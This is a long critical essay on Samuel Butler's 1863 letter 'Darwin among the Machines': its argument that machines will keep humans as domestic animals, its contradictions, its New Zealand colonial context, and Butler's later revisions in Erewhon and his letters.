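Breeders had improved the merino only in ways that suited themselves. If machines kept people in the same way, later generations might be excellent stokers and repairers, but Butler gives no reason to expect them to improve at anything else.

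As evidence that the machines will treat people kindly, Butler says that people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep well on the whole. He even claims that eating meat has added to the happiness of animals "far more than it has detracted from it". Six months earlier, in the Dialogue, he had presented eating meat as part of the struggle for existence. When C. accuses F. of gloating over that struggle, F. replies, "do you eat roast beef or roast mutton?" He means that C. lives by killing weaker creatures, like everything else in nature. The two accounts may both be true, but Butler had clearly considered the harsher one before he wrote the letter.

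Philosophers call the claim about meat the replaceability argument. If nobody ate mutton, farmers would breed far fewer sheep, so the sheep that exist owe their lives to the people who will eat them. *Salt of the Earth*, an essay on the English vegetarian campaigner Henry Salt, credits him with the first serious discussion of the argument. Salt's *The Sanctity of Life* (1898) is a reply to the surgeon Sir Henry Thompson, who had defended meat-eating in almost the same terms as Butler. Thompson wrote that breeding animals for food gave life to millions of creatures, in far more comfort and safety than their wild relatives. The critic Leslie Stephen had made the same point by joking that nobody had a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig.

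Salt thought they were describing a bargain that no animal could have made, because an animal cannot accept terms before it exists and has no choice about them afterwards. He also pointed out that the same reasoning would excuse fox-hunters, who could plead that they preserved foxes, and slave-breeders, who had in fact made the same plea. The example of slave-breeders counts against Butler in particular, since he calls the machines' human attendants slaves.

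Salt's main reply does not convince some philosophers, who hold that an extra happy life makes the world better even though nobody could have asked for it in advance. Their argument still requires the life to be happy, and EA Forum's *Logic of the larder*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, objects that many animals on factory farms have lives that contain more suffering than good. Merinos that grazed freely on a New Zealand hillside before slaughter support Butler's case much better than modern battery hens would.

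The replaceability argument would apply only to people born after the machines had taken over. Anyone alive at the time would already exist, and so would compare a kept life with a free one. Salt quotes Wallace, who thought that wild animals had "full and happy lives" and usually died quickly. If Wallace was right, domestication takes something valuable from an animal. F. in the Dialogue is much gloomier about the wild, where he says famine kills cats in large numbers, and on his view a farm might be a refuge. Butler assumes in the letter, without argument, that the farm is better.

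### Whether need leads to kindness

Butler expects machines to treat people kindly because the machines' existence will be "as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". Dependence alone would not ensure kindness, since people depend on sheep for mutton and kill them for it. Butler answers that machines "cannot kill us and eat us as we do sheep" because they will need people's work. People would therefore be kept for their labour, as horses are.

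Being needed did not keep horses very safe either. Britain relied on them for nearly all its road transport, yet in 1822 Parliament had to pass a law against ill-treating horses and farm animals. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved people for their cotton, but in June 1863, in the third year of the Civil War, few newspaper readers in Christchurch can have thought that this dependence made the planters treat them kindly. An owner who needs labour has good reason to keep his workers fit enough to work, but not to look after those who are too old or to make any of them more comfortable than the work requires.

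Butler supports his claim by imagining that every animal in Great Britain except man died and all dealings with foreign countries stopped. He says the loss of human life would be "something fearful to contemplate", and that machines would be at least as badly off if humanity disappeared. This is probably true, but it concerns the loss of all the animals at once. Butler's run carried about 3,000 sheep, by Booth's account. Losing the whole flock would have ruined him, but he could send one sheep to the butcher without any danger to himself. Machines that needed humanity could be just as careless with individual people.

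Two of Butler's premises also conflict. He expects machines to treat people kindly because they will need them, but in his account they become superior by becoming self-acting, which means doing without attendants. Each improvement that brings machines closer to supremacy therefore reduces their need for people, which would be lowest once people were completely in their power.

### Machines that make machines

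Butler writes that machines will need people to help them give birth to their young, feed them, treat them when they are sick, and bury their dead or work up the "corpses" into new machines. He adds in brackets that the first of these services "will remain always in our hands". But a few lines later he writes that machines depend on people for the survival of their species "until" they develop reproductive organs, which they may eventually do.

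Butler's "always" and "until" contradict each other. Taking "parturition" strictly, to mean giving birth, does little to save his argument. On that reading, people might remain the midwives of machines that had learnt to breed, as a shepherd can help at a lambing without being a parent. But Butler says that machines depend "entirely" on people until their reproductive organs develop, which implies that they will depend on them less afterwards, and it is easier to manage without a midwife than without a parent. The contradiction was probably a slip, but it matters because his reassurance about kind treatment depends on "always" and much of his alarm depends on "until".

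He sensibly explains that such organs might develop because people would want them. A factory owner whose engines bred would never have to buy another, and Butler says that "our infatuated race" would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He then admits that courtship between machines seems a long way off.

Butler adds that machinery is already "begetting machinery", often "after its own kind", a phrase that recalls the creation of the animals in Genesis. This was partly true of the engineering workshops of his day. A lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, could shape the spindles and screws of another lathe. But people still had to smelt the iron, read the drawings and bolt the parts together, so they did most of what an animal's body does when it reproduces.

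Others had written about machine reproduction before Butler. In Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), the narrator looks at industrial Manchester and calls machines making machines "the mystery of mysteries", according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. The botanist Asa Gray came closer to Butler's idea in July 1860, in a magazine article explaining the *Origin*. He compared variation in animals to the small changes a man makes to his boat, and wrote that "if boats could engender" they would pass these changes on as cattle do. Gray was illustrating natural selection, and his "if" acknowledged that boats, unlike cattle, can't reproduce. Butler asked what would happen to people if machines could. There is no evidence that he had read Gray's article.

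The American writer Wilford Hall raised a more technical doubt in 1891, arguing that no inventor would expect a machine to "evolve other inventions even still more complex than itself". Hall was wrong to rule this out. About fifty years later the mathematician John von Neumann showed in theory how a machine could do it, though Butler himself had no idea of a mechanism.

Machines could take over the other services too. In his paper of about 1867, Alfred Marshall suggested that a sufficiently powerful machine "might set to work to dig for its own coal". In *Automata*, a 1929 story by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, machines design their own successors and no longer need people to service them. If machines could fuel, repair and reproduce themselves, the only task on Butler's list left for people would be disposing of dead machines.

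Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", tests Butler's reassurance at a stage when machines still need people for one thing. In Taylor and Dorin's summary of the climax, robots do nearly all the work of making robots, but their human makers keep the secret formula for the robots' living material in a safe. When the robots rebel and surround the factory, the people inside realise that they have only the formula to bargain with, since the robots will die out without it. The robots' need for the formula gives the humans leverage, but it has not stopped the robots from despising and attacking them.

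### Slaves and stokers

After the joke about steam engines, Butler returns to the present and writes that machines are gaining ground "day by day" and that "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend them". This claim and a remark about inventors are the only evidence he gives that the servitude has begun.

Calling the stoker of a mill engine its slave leaves out his employer, who gave him orders, paid him, could dismiss him and kept the profits. The stoker worked long hours in great heat and had to keep up with the engine. His need for wages compelled him to do this, because he might go hungry if he walked out.

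Looking after something does not show that it is in charge. Butler had called his own sheep "the real masters of the place", and shepherds do get up at night for their ewes, but they also decide when the sheep are slaughtered. The master is the one who decides what finally happens to the other, and in 1863 people decided when to scrap an engine.

The number of people who tend machines can grow even as each machine needs less tending. Suppose a town doubles its steam engines from thirty to sixty, while better governors cut the number of attendants per engine from three to two. The total rises from 90 attendants to 120. Butler could therefore have been right about the trend in his own time, but it need not last, because the total would eventually fall if the number per engine kept falling.

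Butler also counts the people who are "devoting the energies of their whole lives" to the development of machines. He must mean engineers and inventors, who are unlikely slaves, since many of them were rich and most had chosen the work. He may mean that their enthusiasm had captured them, which would fit his phrase about an infatuated race. In Laurence Manning's story *The Call of the Mech-Men* (1933), which Taylor and Dorin also discuss, robots find it very funny that people consider themselves the masters of their technology. "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!" says one. But who is master depends on who wanted the result as well as on who does the work.

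"Slaves" therefore fits the individual stoker badly, since he could leave his engine and drive a cart. It fits a whole country rather better, because the people of towns that lived by steam could not all do the same at once. Butler does not draw this distinction, though his last argument depends on it.

Butler first says that the final supremacy of machines is "simply a question of time", and that nobody with "a truly philosophic mind" could doubt it. But he gives no reason why dependence on machinery could not grow for a century and then level off.

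### War to the death

Butler concludes that humanity should instantly declare "war to the death" on machines and destroy "every machine of every sort". The Luddites, textile workers who began smashing knitting frames in Butler's home county of Nottinghamshire in 1811, had attacked machinery in disputes over pay and work, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid properly. Butler, by contrast, objects to machines on behalf of the whole species and shows no interest in who owns them or how they affect wages.

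Butler's "every machine" includes simple tools, because he has already named the lever, the wedge and the pulley as machines. An axe is a wedge and a spade is a lever, as are the blades of the shears his men used on his sheep. But he fears machines because they regulate themselves and may one day reproduce, and a spade will do neither. Gillott (2011) describes the compromise in *Erewhon*, where people destroy only the machines invented in the previous 271 years and keep the more primitive ones. The letter's reasoning supports a limited measure like that far better than the total destruction Butler demands.

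A war to end the mechanical kingdom for good would have to target libraries and engineers as well as machines, because designs pass from maker to maker and an engineer who had lost all his engines would still know how to build one. Butler could defend destroying even the lever by arguing that every machine descends from it, so sparing it would let the whole line start again.

Butler wants people to return to "the primeval condition of the race". In a second article on machines, "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), he denied that any such condition had existed, writing that no known people lacked mechanical appliances and that a race without them would be "not men at all". Māori gardeners, for instance, worked the soil with a digging stick, which is a lever. Giving up all machines would therefore put people in a position that no human society on record had been in, rather than restore an older and simpler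 life.

Most people would not have survived the destruction of all machines. The population of Great Britain rose from about ten and a half million in 1801 to about twenty-three million in 1861, and it depended on ploughs, mills, railways and imported grain. Even the smaller population of 1801 had needed ploughs and mills. The settlers in Canterbury could not have sailed home, because sailors hoist sails with pulleys. They had more than thirty sheep per person but would have had no knives to butcher them.

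E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence. In his story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and depend on a single Machine for all their bodily needs. Their civilisation collapses when the part that repairs the Machine breaks down. That collapse is accidental, whereas Butler proposed causing one deliberately and did not discuss the harm it would do.

### The dilemma

Butler anticipates the objection that destroying the machines is impossible. If it is, he writes, this "proves that the mischief is already done", and people have created a race of beings that they no longer have the power to destroy. No event could prove him wrong, since he holds that people should destroy the machines at once if they can and are already slaves if they can't.

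| What happens | How Butler could explain it |
|---|---|
| People destroy every machine | They acted in time, and nobody will ever know whether the danger was real |
| People try and fail | The machines are already too strong |
| People refuse because it would cost too much | Their servitude has begun |
| People refuse because they like machines | They are "absolutely acquiescent" |
| Machines go on serving people for a thousand years | It is "simply a question of time" |

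A man who forecast rain could keep an equally good record by describing every dry day as rain that had not yet arrived. Butler's forecast could still be true, but his readers' refusal to smash their watches was no evidence for it.

Butler's argument relies largely on the ambiguity of the word "impossible". It could mean that the machines would physically prevent people from destroying them, that destroying them would cause mass starvation, or that people do not want to destroy them. The machines have the upper hand only in the first case. Starvation would be a sign of dependence, but people also depend on drinking water without being its slaves. Unwillingness shows only that people value what machines do for them, though Butler would call that acquiescence.

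Butler's own imaginary disaster is the best reply to his argument. He had just said that if the people of Great Britain lost their animals, there would be a fearful loss of life. By the test he applies to machines, this would make people the slaves of their cattle and sheep, yet his whole forecast assumes that people are the masters of their animals. If people can be masters of something they cannot do without, then their inability to give up machines does not prove that machines have enslaved them.

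Still, Butler was right about how dependence on machines grows. Suppose a district can feed 1,000 people without machinery, new machines let it feed two per cent more each year, and the population grows to match. If the farmers scrapped the machines after one year, there would be twenty people too many for the food supply. After thirty-five years the district would have about 2,000 people, and scrapping the machines would leave about 1,000 of them without food. Each year's improvement would have been small and welcome, and nobody would have decided to make 1,000 lives depend on the machinery.

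Skills disappear as machines replace them. When spinning mills put hand-spinners out of business, the spinners stopped teaching their daughters, and after a generation or two few people could have gone back to the old method. Giving up machines is therefore easiest at the beginning, when nobody sees any reason to do it, and by the time the reason is plain it may be too difficult.

This part of the argument, unlike the dilemma, can be checked against history. In 1763 steam engines were used mainly to pump water out of mines, and Britain could have given them up with some loss of coal and tin. By 1863 they powered its mills, railways and many of its ships. The observation also holds whether or not machines ever have minds or wishes. But it supports a more modest conclusion than Butler's, that there is reason to think carefully before relying on a new machine for something essential, and to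 keep other ways of doing the job. Destroying every machine at once would make sense only if the worst outcome were certain, and Butler's only argument for that was his appeal to philosophic minds.

### Why fight a kind master?

Butler never explains why people should fight to the death against rulers who will make them better off. According to his own forecast, they would be giving up comfort and wise government for hunger. Anyone who believed him and cared only about happiness ought to side with the machines.

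The letter does suggest a practical reason to fight early. The machines would be kind to people because they need human help, but Butler says that they may become able to reproduce without it. Even a well-treated horse depends on what its owner decides later. If people wait until the machines no longer need them, they will have lost both their protection and their chance of winning. This explanation fits Butler's letter better than the others, although he did not connect these points himself.

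Another reason is that freedom may matter apart from comfort. John Stuart Mill had argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not let a person sell himself into slavery, even willingly, because he would be using his liberty to abolish it. Butler ends with a similar complaint, that people are "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage", and does not mention pain or overwork there. Kind treatment makes this worse, since contented slaves have little reason to rebel.

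Comfort might also harm people. In *The Machine* (1935), by the American science fiction writer John W. Campbell, a machine looks after a human-like race so well that they lose their intelligence and ability to look after themselves. The machine finally leaves the planet for their own good. Butler, by contrast, wrote in 1863 that domesticated people would "improve".

Butler addresses his call to destroy the machines to the "well-wisher of his species", and he may have thought loyalty to one's species was justification enough. A person can take his own side in a war without believing it is the better one, and Butler had just spent a paragraph explaining that the machines were morally superior. Or he may have meant the conflict between the happy captivity and the call to arms as a joke. His later statements bear on that question.

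Butler ends the letter with a joke. After demanding war against the machines "instantly", he presents the whole subject free of charge to the members of the "Philosophical Society", presumably Haast's new Institute, and offers to work on it himself at a "future and indefinite period".

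## What the letter owes to colonial life

Joseph Jones (1959), in *The Cradle of Erewhon*, traced much of Butler's satire to his years in New Zealand. Jones, an American professor of English (not Butler's biographer, Festing Jones), became interested in the subject in 1953, when he came across material in *The Press* while lecturing in New Zealand. He wrote that "Had Butler stayed home there would have been no 'Erewhon'", and Brassington quoted the passage with approval in a review for the same newspaper, *An American Scholar Views Butler and "Erewhon"* (1960). Jones's claim is easy to believe of the novel, which opens on a sheep station among recognisable mountains, but it is harder to show that "Darwin among the Machines" could only have come from a settler colony, because the letter has no setting.

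Butler does not mention New Zealand, Canterbury or Māori in the letter. The only ship he names is the *Great Eastern*, and the country he imagines losing all its animals is Great Britain. The "Philosophical Society" of the last paragraph is probably Haast's Institute, but many English towns had a philosophical society. Butler could write as a colonist when he wanted to. Six months earlier, he had filled the Dialogue with runs, tussocks and "our own mobs of sheep".

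Some of the letter's language still sounds colonial, but naturalists used most of the same words, and Butler could have found them in a book from London. In the letter, machines will hold "supremacy" while people become "the inferior race", pass from a "wild state" into "domestication" and work as slaves. "Race" occurs nine times. Butler applies it to humanity as a whole, to machines and once to clocks, but never to one people among others. Darwin had used it in much the same way in the subtitle of the *Origin*, which refers to "favoured races in the struggle for life", and he called his first chapter "Variation under Domestication".

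### A stockman imagines being stock

Perhaps Butler, who spent his days managing animals, wondered what it would be like to be one of them. Philip Armstrong's article *Samuel Butler's Sheep* (2012) is about his flock, but the letter's wording most closely matches what Butler wrote about his bullocks.

In his account of driving a loaded dray to his run in October 1860, Butler calls the bullock a "good, slow, steady, patient slave" if nobody hurries him, and says that bullocks have played a very important part in the advancement of civilisation. In the letter, he writes that machines "will be attended by patient slaves", meaning people. This may echo his description of the bullock, since he goes on to compare people of the future to the horse and the dog. But the phrase was common enough that he could have used it twice without remembering the first time.

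Bullocks also suit the argument better than sheep, because the machines would keep people for their labour. Butler knew how farmers treated draught animals. One night he took pity on his tired team and let them graze loose, then lost a day looking for them. He resolved to confine them next time even if they starved. When a bullock called Possum stuck in a swampy creek for two hours, the men beat him while Butler lay on the bank and "occasionally" interceded. Three years later, he wrote that people treat their cattle "on the whole, with great kindness", though he must have known of many exceptions.

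Butler seems to have learnt very little about animals while growing up in a country parish in Nottinghamshire, although he had the opportunity. He told his family that all horses looked alike to him unless they differed violently in colour. He was twenty-four when he first saw anyone kill a sheep, at a hut in the Canterbury back country. He found it rather unpleasant, expected to get used to it, and noted that the same knife was used to carve the mutton at dinner. His practical knowledge of domestic animals therefore came mostly from New Zealand.

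Canterbury farmers spoke of themselves as if they were their sheep, which also put a man in the place of his animals, as the letter does. Butler marvelled most that, in this way of speaking, the owner himself "lambs down" at lambing time.

Butler left out the part of sheep farming that most resembled Darwin's theory. He says that people will "improve" under the machines but does not describe the machines choosing which people may breed, or sorting them in yards and getting rid of the worst. He had not forgotten the practice, since he had used the word "culled" freely in the Dialogue, but he may have thought that mentioning it would spoil his picture of a kindly government. The livestock explanation still has a firm basis in Butler's words, because he makes the comparison himself in the letter and had written about working animals in similar terms.

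### Cats, flies and grass

In Canterbury, Butler also saw new species replacing old ones up close, which could have suggested a successor to humanity. In March 1860, more than three years before Haast told Darwin the same thing, he reported that the English house-fly soon drove the local bluebottle away from a sheep station. He also noticed how quickly settlers and their stock changed the ground. Fire dried up swamps, cattle trod paths through them, and sheep carried the seeds of the best grasses and trampled them in. Butler thought one year of grazing made a noticeable difference. On one journey, he and a companion burnt the river flats as they rode, and people saw the smoke more than fifty miles away.

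Butler's cat offers a closer parallel with machines, though he never drew it. He took her to his first hut because rats were stealing meat from the plates. The rats disappeared, and three weeks after her arrival she had kittens. By the time of the Dialogue, he was describing cats as breeding on the province's runs with little or nothing to check them. People had brought in a useful animal and it had multiplied without their help, as he imagines in the letter that machines may eventually do.

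But the cats hunted the quail until hardly any were left, whereas Butler's machines keep people alive and look after them. A writer thinking mainly of introduced animals would more naturally have predicted extinction. Unlike the quail, the people in the letter also build their own successors.

Butler also looked beyond New Zealand for the letter's example of extinction. He says that clocks may die out "like the earlier saurians", the giant reptiles familiar from English fossils. Canterbury had its own extinct giant, the moa, a flightless bird that Butler believed had stood some fifteen feet high. Soon after he landed, two farming brothers showed him moa bones they had ploughed up, and James Smithies's *Return Migration and the Mechanical Age* lists digging up moa bones among Butler's own activities in the colony. A comparison with the moa would have made the same point and pleased readers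 in Christchurch.

Elsewhere, Butler connected plants with colonists. Robinson, in *Samuel Butler, 1835–1902* (2008), reports an unpublished note in which Butler compares European weeds with European men because both "oust the native growths". Robinson gives no date for the note, and Butler was still writing down memories of New Zealand almost forty years after the events, so it may be much later than the letter. The note shows that he saw colonisation as a kind of displacement, but it does not mention machines. The ecological explanation therefore rests on good evidence of what Butler had observed, but very little evidence of what he had in mind when he wrote the letter.

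### The war and the land

In one political interpretation, the letter describes colonisation turned against the colonisers. The machines are a more powerful race that arrives, gains ground "day by day" and rules the people already there, for their own good. Settlers in New Zealand were doing something similar to Māori. *Being Cut Off from All One's Kind* (Matthews 2012) gives about 2,000 non-Māori immigrants up to 1839 and about 28,000 by 1852. By the end of the 1850s, settlers outnumbered Māori. The British held that the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi had given them full sovereignty, but many Māori did not accept this, and in 1858 several North Island tribes chose their own king.

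War over land began in Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island, in March 1860, two months after Butler landed. It stopped in 1861 and resumed in May 1863. The renewed fighting could have prompted Butler's letter, but the British invasion of the Waikato, the centre of the Māori King's support, came a month after it, on 12 July. Butler's call for "war to the death" and "no quarter" would have sounded less abstract to New Zealanders that winter than it does now. That July, Butler's friend Haast passed on to Darwin the prediction that Māori would disappear as the native rat had.

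According to Robinson, *The Press* opposed the war in its editorials, and informed opinion in Christchurch was strongly sympathetic to Māori. He thinks Butler, a friend of the editorial staff, was probably at least as liberal as they were. This is a reasonable guess, but people do not always share the politics of the newspaper they write for, and Robinson is describing the 1860s in general, not the issues published around 13 June.

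Butler's own remarks about Māori are scattered and rather slight. In *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement*, the brothers who show him the moa bones have also ploughed up stone battle-axes. On the Hurunui river he sees traces of camps left by "the few Maories" of the settlement on their way to the west coast. They had built shelters of sticks and grass, each big enough for one person, and he remarks, "How comfortable!" At one station the people mistake him for a Māori from a distance and then treat him very kindly. Robinson says Butler was sometimes mistaken for a Māori because his skin was so dark.

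Much of the back country looked empty to Butler, who told his family that an Englishman could hardly imagine land without any sign of human existence. Wakefield had described colonisation as settlement on "unoccupied land", and Matthews points out that Wakefield's plans depended on ignoring the claims of the people who lived there. Butler's serious rivals for grazing were other sheep farmers. Because he thought the land was empty, his letter is less likely to be a disguised confession about taking it.

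Butler's later notes give Māori more attention. Robinson finds admiration in them for Māori resilience and humour, and retells a story about a chief who spoke to a surveyor during the wars. The chief said he would stop shooting soldiers, because the Queen could replace one for a shilling, and shoot surveyors instead, because they cost much more to make. Butler evidently enjoyed the chief's grasp of the army's economics. This suggests that he did not take Māori decline for granted, though the note on weeds suggests otherwise.

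The article "Lucubratio Ebria", which Butler sent to *The Press* from England in 1865, comes closer than the 1863 letter to linking machinery with ideas about colonised peoples. Butler argues that inventions are extra limbs and that people advance by adding to them. He says that among "savage tribes" a lack of implements produces "a state of things scarcely human at all". Ranking peoples by their tools was a common way of justifying European rule, and Butler does it without apparent irony. His examples are Australian and Chinese, and he does not mention Māori. The article makes it less likely that the 1863 letter was a protest against colonisation.

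By 1872 Butler was satirising colonial exploitation openly, though he gave no hint of that target in the 1863 letter. At the end of *Erewhon*, the narrator proposes a scheme modelled on the shipping of Pacific islanders to Queensland's sugar plantations as indentured labourers. Butler takes this example from a real paragraph in *The Times*, which makes his target clear. Robinson reads the passage as "savage indignation". Robinson also shows that Chowbok, the narrator's drunken and untruthful native guide, outwits the narrator at every turn. H. G. Wells was just as direct in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), where he reminds readers what Europeans did to the Tasmanians and asks them to consider it before judging the Martians.

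One passage in the letter suits the political interpretation well. Butler says that people will be better off under the machines' "beneficent rule" than in their "present wild state", and colonial governments often defended themselves in similar terms. He may have been mocking them. But in the same paragraph he draws his own comparison with farming, explaining the machines' kindness by pointing to how people treat horses, dogs, cattle and sheep.

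Matthews offers a different postcolonial reading, in which the colonist's own identity is at risk. She notes that Butler felt on the voyage out as though someone had taken his past life and left him another by mistake. When he landed, he found no letters at the post office because they had gone to a namesake hundreds of miles away. She argues that he played down the dangers of the voyage for his family and that the fear returned in *Erewhon* as a terrifying river crossing. Her reading depends on comparing two accounts of travel, so it would be hard to extend to the letter, which contains no journey and no settler. Both forms of the political interpretation rely on context alone to explain the letter.

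### What came by post

Most of the letter's materials were British, and they reached Butler on paper. The magazine article on hybrid ducks that he copied out on 17 May 1863 had appeared in London on 10 January, so it took at most a little over four months to reach him. The *Origin*, *Hamlet*, the steam engine and the history of clocks were equally available to a reader in London. Even the publisher of Joseph Jones's book concedes, in its summary, that Butler was not the first person of his time to protest against the machine as "the enslaver of man".

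The idea of turning masters into animals was also older than the colony, and Butler could have thought of it without keeping sheep in Canterbury. In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), rational horses rule over human-like creatures called Yahoos and have four of them pull a sledge. Robinson connects the reversals in *Erewhon* with life in the southern hemisphere, where Christmas falls at midsummer, the south is cold, and settlers judge a scholar by his skill as a butcher. The same explanation could apply to the letter, which is also built on a reversal, but Robinson himself mentions Richard Brome's comedy *The Antipodes*, performed in 1638, two centuries before Britain colonised New Zealand.

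Alfred Marshall, who had not lived in a colony, also applied natural selection to machines, in Cambridge a few years after Butler. The letter's main ideas, at least, could therefore have arisen outside a settler colony. But Swift's masters are horses, and Marshall's machine does not keep people. Butler combined the two ideas by making people the domestic animals of machines, and this is the part of the letter with the closest parallels to his life in Canterbury.

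Christchurch also gave Butler somewhere to publish. Joseph Jones wrote that the town "liked a man of intelligence with literary pretensions", and thought *The Press* important to Butler's career. An unknown man of twenty-seven would have had more trouble persuading a London daily to print a long letter about the evolution of machines. In Christchurch, Butler knew the founder and the sub-editor of *The Press*, and its readers had already seen several months of his letters on Darwin.

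Brassington accepted Joseph Jones's general case but not all his evidence. He wrote that Jones "shoots quickly and inquires later". He found the chapter on Māori influence in *Erewhon* original, but his first impulse was to reject some of its inferences. Jones had looked to Easter Island for the source of the novel's statues, while Brassington privately believed, on what he called inadequate grounds, that Butler had found them up Forest Creek.

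The newest book on the subject, Roger Robinson's *Haunted by Erewhon* (2026), credits the colony with a large influence on Butler. Its publisher says that his four years there shaped his mind, his art and his vision of the modern world. Robinson draws on fifty years of research and much of Butler's own writing, but he tells the story as a first-person narrative, so readers have to separate what Butler wrote from what Robinson has reconstructed. The best check would have been the original letters home that Butler destroyed. In his 1901 preface, as quoted in *Butler and Mesopotamia*, Butler names the upper Rangitata as the place where he wrote "Darwin among the Machines", but not as the source of the idea.

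## Butler's rewritings and what he said he meant, 1863 to 1901

Butler ended the letter by offering to work on the subject later. Over the next nine years he expanded the argument for a London journal, contradicted it in another article for *The Press*, and put both versions into *Erewhon*. In 1872, 1880 and 1901 he also explained what he had meant, and his explanations do not quite agree.

### Replies in Christchurch

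A caption in *Babbage Meets Darwin* records that the letter began at the foot of the second column of the front page and finished on page two. Haast reported that Butler's squibs had "made a noise", so people in Christchurch presumably talked about the letter, but there is little sign that they wrote to the paper about it. In *Canterbury Pieces*, Streatfeild reprinted the Savoyard's side of the quarrel over Darwin but no reply to Cellarius. The only certain reply in *The Press* came from Butler himself two years later.

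On 15 September 1863 the paper printed another long letter, of more than two columns, under the heading "From Our Mad Correspondent". Joseph Jones, the American professor, thought Butler very likely wrote it. He set out his reasons in *The Cradle of Erewhon* and reprinted the letter as an appendix, according to an editor's note printed with *Butler and Mesopotamia*.

Butler could have written it, because he was in Christchurch that month arranging to sell his run and knew the people who produced the paper. The heading also suits his sense of humour, since he called his next article on machines a drunken meditation. But a friend could have imitated him, and Butler mentioned only two pieces on machines in *The Press* when he looked back in 1880 and 1901. Joseph Jones's "strong likelihood" is about as much as the evidence supports.

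### Rivals or limbs

In July 1865 Butler published two articles that took opposite views of machines. "The Mechanical Creation", a longer version of the 1863 letter, appeared on 1 July in *The Reasoner*, a London paper run by the secularist George Holyoake. Readers in London knew nothing of A.M. and the Savoyard. The new title replaced Darwin's name with "creation", a word that Holyoake's unbelieving readers would have connected with Genesis.

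On 29 July *The Press* printed "Lucubratio Ebria", in which Butler called it a mistake to treat machines as separate beings that will one day triumph over humanity. He argued that they are extra limbs, which people make for themselves and carry outside their bodies. He blamed the mistake on "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself, a trick he had already played when writing as A.M.

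Butler refers in the article to "the late Mr. Cobden". The politician Richard Cobden died on 2 April 1865, so Butler must have written at least that passage after then. The post from London took about two months, so he had probably sent the article off by early June. It would therefore already have been at sea when *The Reasoner* printed his case for machines as rivals, which the article argues against.

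Butler may have written the London essay months earlier and changed his mind before there was space to print it. More likely, he thought both views were worth arguing, since he used both again in *Erewhon*. He also kept pretending to be a local correspondent, writing "The rich man can go from here to England" while he was in England.

Butler wrote the article carefully. Part of his covering letter survives in *The Germs of Erewhon and of Life and Habit*, a section of Festing Jones's edition of Butler's *Note-Books*. Butler explained that he was not sending the article to FitzGerald, the paper's founder, because FitzGerald was too lenient with him and would be sure to print it. He wanted the opinion of a "sterner critic". He said he had written almost every sentence with deliberation, and "upon tea, not upon whiskey".

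### The argument in *Erewhon*

In *Erewhon*, a professor argues in a treatise that machines will overtake people, and he persuades his country to destroy its machines. Another writer replies that machines are extra human limbs, but Butler gives that view only a couple of pages.

Butler copied some of the 1863 letter almost word for word. The watch is still a "little creature", and clocks may still die out, though he now compares them to ichthyosauri instead of "saurians". The professor then adds that he fears none of the existing machines, only the extraordinary speed at which they are becoming something different. This answers an obvious objection to the letter, that a machine such as a watch poses no danger.

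The professor also considers whether machines could ever be conscious, a question Cellarius had avoided. He admits that they have little consciousness now, but says this gives people "no security" for the future, since a mollusc has not much consciousness either. The comparison is a good reason not to judge a line of development by its early stages, but it does not show that machines are at an early stage of anything, because many creatures have never become more conscious than molluscs.

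Butler had contradicted himself in the letter on whether machines would always need people to reproduce, and he found a better answer for the novel. As *Babbage Meets Darwin* explains, the professor compares a complicated machine to "a city or society" and asks how many machines have not been produced by other machines. Some flowers cannot breed without bees, and in an ant colony only some of the ants reproduce. Machines might likewise reproduce as a group, with people in the place of the bees, even if no single machine could copy itself.

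Butler also reversed his forecast for the human body. Domesticated people "improve" in the letter, but in the novel machines may make the strong and the weak so nearly equal that physical strength stops mattering, and the whole human body may become rudimentary.

### The "second article"

In August 1901 Butler wrote a new preface to *Erewhon* because his publisher wanted a few words on how the book came about. He named "Darwin among the Machines" as the first part he wrote. He said that a second article on the same subject had appeared in *The Press* shortly afterwards, but that he had no copy and did not remember the date.

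In December 1960 J. B. Primrose, who had been reading the preface, wrote to *The Press* to ask whether anyone had searched the files for this article. The editor replied in a note that pointed to the Mad Correspondent's letter. The date is fairly close, since that letter came out about three months after the first, but the editor gave no other reason for thinking Butler meant it.

Butler had described the missing article more fully in *Unconscious Memory* (1880), in a passage quoted in Kerrigan's *Samuel Butler and the Rhetoric of Development* (2011). Butler says there that he gave up his first idea for the view that machines are limbs carried outside the body, and that he published a second letter saying so, he thought, "a few days or weeks later than June 13, 1863". That view is plainly the argument of "Lucubratio Ebria", and Kerrigan takes that to be the piece Butler meant, although it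 appeared more than two years after the first letter.

Butler's memory for dates was bad enough to explain the gap. In October 1901, ten weeks after he dated the preface, he hesitated between 1863 and 1864 as the year Darwin had written to him about the Savoyard controversy, and chose 1864. Jones later showed that it was 1865. By 1901 Butler had not seen "Lucubratio Ebria" for decades, having lost his only copy before he wrote *Erewhon*. He had also written it as if he were still in the colony, which may have helped him to misdate it.

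"Lucubratio Ebria" is almost certainly the second article. Butler might have published an earlier article with the same argument, now lost, but "Lucubratio Ebria" corrects Cellarius as though nobody had done so before, which would be odd if Butler had already done it in 1863. This doesn't settle who wrote the Mad Correspondent's letter, because Butler could have written that too and forgotten it, or not counted it.

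### "For mere fun"

When *Erewhon* came out anonymously in 1872, some reviewers took its chapters on machines for an attack on Darwin. On 11 May, two weeks before the *Athenaeum* revealed who had written the book, Butler wrote to Darwin, told him he was the author and tried to correct this reading. The Darwin Correspondence Project, which edits Darwin's letters from the manuscripts, prints the letter as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*.

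Butler says there that he had worked out "the obviously absurd theory" that machines are about to supplant the human race. Festing Jones's biography has "previously absurd", which would imply that the theory was no longer absurd once Butler had worked it out. The Project's reading, "obviously", makes much better sense in a letter of reassurance.

Butler wrote that he first developed the idea "for mere fun", because it amused him and he thought it would amuse others, and "without a particle of serious meaning". In the novel *Erewhon*, however, he wanted to use it to show how easily a writer could make an absurd proposition plausible with a little ingenuity and some departure from scientific method. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, an English bishop who happened to share his surname.

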